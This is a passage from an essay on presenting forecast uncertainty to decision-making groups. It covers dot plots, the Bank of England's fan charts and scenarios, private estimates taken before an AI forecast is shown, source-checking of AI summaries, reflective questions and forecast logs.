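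*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested animations, intervals, density plots and 20-dot plots, each with and without a line marking the average. The formats that gave the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. The line made people discount the uncertainty slightly, which is a reason not to draw a thick one through 21 June. However, bus riders in Kay and colleagues' research wanted a single predicted time along with the uncertainty, and directors who have to book a venue will probably want one too.

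### Trust, AI forecasts and groups

Some analysts leave the range out of an estimate because they fear it will make them look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numeric range. The participants were members of the public reading about topics such as migration, so trust may fall further when a chief executive asks for a launch date and gets a range.

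The format of a display may matter less than the quality of its probabilities, since no format can correct a badly calibrated launch forecast. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made better decisions on tasks such as assessing borrowers when they saw an AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Its second experiment showed either a single probability or a whole distribution, as a needle or a dotplot, and the benefit held across these formats. The confidence displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did not bring this benefit, probably because the scores were poor.

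These experiments all tested individuals, and a chart may have a different effect in a meeting. Twenty minutes in, members are likely to be talking about "late June" rather than the dots. A chair can at least keep the chart on the screen and ask for a decision about the 20%, such as whether to pay for a fallback stand at an autumn fair.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), whose nine members vote on UK interest rates, is unusually public about how it handles uncertainty. It has published fan charts with its inflation and growth forecasts since the 1990s.

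In 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation rose far above its predictions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended eliminating the fan charts. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, the reasons were that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid them little attention. Bernanke also wanted less emphasis on the central forecast and more on scenarios, which describe how events might unfold differently. As quoted in City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he argues that scenarios would tell the public more about the reasons for policy choices and how well the plans would hold up if conditions changed. The Bank accepted all twelve of his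 recommendations.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated, though those for GDP growth were less so. A statistical method did better in some respects, particularly for extreme outcomes. These findings partly answer the complaint about the charts' foundations but not the one about attention, since readers who skip a chart don't benefit from its accuracy.

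*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep the fan charts "for now" but change how it made them. It would base the width of the fan only on past forecast errors. If the committee thought inflation was more likely to be above the forecast than below it, it would say so in words and no longer adjust the chart.

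This separates the record from the committee's opinion, but readers then have to combine the two themselves. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of combination. People see a forecast with a band around it, sometimes with a line of text about the forecasters' confidence, and decide whether to switch off an electrical circuit. The paper cites earlier research on simpler forecasts, which suggests that showing both can make people more risk-averse. If a project team prints "low confidence" under a range that is already wide for the same reason, members may count the same doubt twice.

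### Three scenarios and no forecast

War in the Middle East then made energy prices very hard to predict. The April edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios, A, B and C. It had no central forecast, for the first time since the start of the Covid pandemic, according to *Central reservations*, a speech by MPC member Taylor (2026).

Taylor accepts that scenarios help to explain risks, but argues that they can't replace a forecast with probabilities. Readers may assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely, and may misjudge the extreme one. Bank staff had based scenario C on energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, so markets saw about a 5% chance of prices at least that high. A reader who thought the three scenarios were equally likely would give C a one-in-three chance.

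The scenarios also changed two things at once, energy prices and how strongly wages and other prices would respond to them. Three settings for each give nine combinations, but the Bank published only the three in which both rose together, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference between scenarios A and C came from energy prices. Taylor plotted all nine, but concedes that this makes the picture less simple.

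Taylor also defends the fan chart, blaming its poor reputation on faulty forecasts and on mixing statistics with ad hoc judgment. Taylor adds that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", meaning that leaving out the chart doesn't make the future more certain.

Others think the change was right. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former committee members say scenarios suit such uncertain times.

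The Bank has since partly reversed this change. The July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* again had a central projection, alongside a milder and an adverse scenario. It warned that these did not "reflect the full distribution of risks" and stated in words that inflation was more likely to be above the projection than below it. The overview of the November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* gives a single path, with inflation rising to around 5% by mid-2027. It says that how fast inflation falls after that depends on energy prices, wages and demand, but gives no probabilities for them.

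This evidence doesn't show which display leads to better interest rate decisions, because the economy changed along with the charts. But the Bank's experience suggests that scenarios and probabilities help answer different questions. A project team could use both by labelling each dot with the cause of the delay. Of the four dots that represent missing the fair, three might be labelled "fails first safety test" and one "late supplier". The team would then see how likely it is to miss the fair and which problem to work on first.

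### Asking members before showing the AI's forecast

Once a forecast is on the screen, members tend to start from it and adjust. To avoid this, the chair can ask each member to write down the chance of missing the fair before anyone sees the assistant's answer. Suppose the five members write 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and the assistant then forecasts 20%.

An AI can still influence people who write down their own estimate first. It seems to have influenced the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia and the people in the income experiment by Li and colleagues, all of whom had already recorded their views. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from them how much writing an estimate beforehand helps.

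The private estimates make the AI's influence visible. Without them, nobody could have measured how far the executives' forecasts moved. If a member of the launch team goes from 60% to 25% after reading the assistant's forecast, the chair can ask what new information justified the change. Perhaps the member learned that the safety laboratory has a free slot in May, or perhaps they just assumed that the assistant knew better.

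The procedure takes a few minutes, but it can make people too attached to their first answer, as happened with the more confident participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Telling people that the first estimate is only a note and doesn't count as a vote may help. This evidence comes from experiments on individuals, not from committees using the procedure in their normal work.

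### Showing the spread of estimates

If the chair reported only the median of the five estimates, 20%, it would look like strong agreement, because the assistant also forecast 20%. Showing all five would prompt somebody to ask about the 60%, which may have come from the engineer who runs the safety tests. A list like this would also have shown, before the estimate went out, that Kent's board disagreed about what "a serious possibility" meant.

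If the members see the assistant's 20% first, their estimates may bunch around it, and the group could mistake them for five independent opinions. Estimates that look independent can also agree because everyone has read a report with the same mistake in it. The spread of estimates therefore shows how much the members disagree, which may understate the uncertainty about the launch date.

Some organizations already publish individual views. Taylor points to the Federal Reserve's "dot plot", which shows the interest rate path that each policymaker prefers. Its dots represent people's views, not equally likely outcomes as in some other dot plots. Since November 2025, the MPC's minutes have given each member space to explain their own position, as Dhami and colleagues describe. Neither case was a test of whether publishing individual views improves decisions.

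Openness also has drawbacks. Taylor observes that the members' separate paragraphs have made it harder for the MPC to give a collective message. In a company, a junior member may not want their name beside the 60% on the screen. Leaving off the names protects that person but hides that the highest estimate came from the person who knows most about the tests. The chair could show the numbers without names and then invite anyone to explain an estimate, including one that isn't their own.

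### Putting the source beside the claim

The team's launch forecast may depend on a sentence in an AI-written summary, such as "Safety certification takes four weeks". If the summary links to its source, a member can find out that the laboratory wrote "Certification can take as little as four weeks". Printing the laboratory's sentence next to the claim is better still, because members can see it without clicking.

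*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that sources made people rely less on incorrect answers. But readers have to use the sources, and Villavicencio and colleagues found that step-by-step confidence scores made people less likely to click on links. Both experiments tested individuals answering questions, and neither involved an organization's own papers.

A link also proves only that a source exists. The four-week claim would have a valid link, and a hurried reader might take it as a sign that somebody had checked the wording. Links from the summary can't reveal the caveats it left out. A more demanding version would also list each caveat in the source and mark where it appears in the summary, if anywhere.

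Checking 60 claims at a minute each would take an hour. A team with less time could check the few that would change its decision if they were wrong, such as the certification time.

### A second check on certainty

Telling a model to preserve a source's level of certainty reduces distortion but doesn't eliminate it, so a later check could catch some of what remains. The scoring method Belem and colleagues used would work as an office procedure. A model would compare each important claim with its source sentence, in both orders and without being told which is the original, and a person would read the pairs it flags. The comparison should always be with the original document, because small changes can add up over several rewrites.

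The check will raise false alarms. At the 13% rate in the researchers' early trial, a reviewer of a paper with 60 faithful claims could expect about eight unnecessary flags, which is tolerable. Missed distortions are a bigger worry, because members may stop reading critically once a paper has passed the check. Running the check with a different model from the one that wrote the paper may help a little, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

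This evidence concerns how well a model judges pairs of sentences. It doesn't show that a board would make better decisions with such a check.

### Questions that force reflection

Software can also make people answer a question before they accept an AI's work. This idea, which designers call a cognitive forcing function, comes from safety practices in medicine and aviation, such as making a doctor name an alternative diagnosis. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on office writing with 214 people in the UK and the US.

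Participants reviewed five AI-written drafts, along with the AI's plan for each. The tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying up a city council's minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. For the minutes, for example, the plan left out an essential step. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the software:

- Assumptions: participants chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, from a list or in their own words.
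- What if: they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both sets of questions, one after the other.
- No questions, just a button to proceed.

People who answered the assumptions questions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than those who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, the comparison that matters most to a team deciding whether to use such questions. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

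An adjusted analysis in the same paper may have swapped accurate and inaccurate judgments. It gives people with the assumptions questions 0.45 times the odds of an accurate judgment compared with people who had no questions, which would suggest that the questions did harm. But it also makes people look more accurate on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. A swap is the simplest explanation, and if so, the assumptions questions helped by a fair amount. The analysis would have to be rerun to be sure.

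People rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although this version did not significantly reduce their errors and was more mentally demanding than the assumptions questions alone. In separate interviews, one person complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research, too, the questions that did most to reduce overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating.

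The experiment had no groups and no real decisions, so using its method in a board meeting would be a guess, but trying it would take only five minutes. Before accepting the launch forecast, the team could ask what the forecast assumes about certification, the supplier and staff holidays. Members should write their own list of assumptions before seeing the assistant's. In the experiment, people chose from assumptions written by GPT-4o, and an assistant that left the holidays out of its forecast might well leave them out of its list too.

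### Keeping a forecast log

All of these procedures leave the team unsure whether its forecasts deserve belief. Only a record of past forecasts and their outcomes can settle that, and the record has to exist before the outcomes do, because people remember their old predictions generously. An entry for the launch might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will customers be able to buy the product before 12 July? |
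| Assistant's forecast | 80% yes (with the model's name and the date) |
| Members' forecasts before seeing it | 90%, 85%, 80%, 60%, 40% |
| Main assumptions | The product passes its first safety test; the supplier delivers by 1 May |
| Outcome | To fill in on 12 July |

The question needs exact wording so that the team doesn't argue in July about whether a launch to ten pilot customers counts. The model's name matters because a new version may be calibrated differently.

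The assumptions behind a forecast are easy to forget, but they help to explain why it missed. Bernanke recommended that Bank of England staff report significant forecast errors and their sources, and in January the Bank published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Taylor cites the report's finding that much of the largest error, in late 2022, came from energy prices, which changed after Russia invaded Ukraine. With the right energy prices, the Bank's models would have predicted much of the inflation. Similarly, if the product misses the fair because the supplier went bankrupt, the team may have little reason to distrust the assistant's estimate of how long testing takes.

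A log can also reveal bias, because a year of forecasts that prove too high suggests a fault in the method, whereas a single one may be bad luck. Taylor describes errors from February 2025 to February 2026 that were repeatedly in the same direction, and partly blames the interest rate path that the forecasts took from financial markets.

The Bank's reports show that an organization can keep and publish such a record, but they don't show that doing so improves its decisions. Logging a forecast takes perhaps five minutes. A bigger problem is that members may start to give safe answers near 50% if they think the log will affect their bonuses, so it is better to use it to correct forecasts than to grade people. A useful record also takes years to build. A team that makes one launch forecast a year will learn almost nothing about its calibration in a decade, but one that also logs monthly forecasts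 about deliveries, test results and costs could have a hundred scored forecasts within two or three years.
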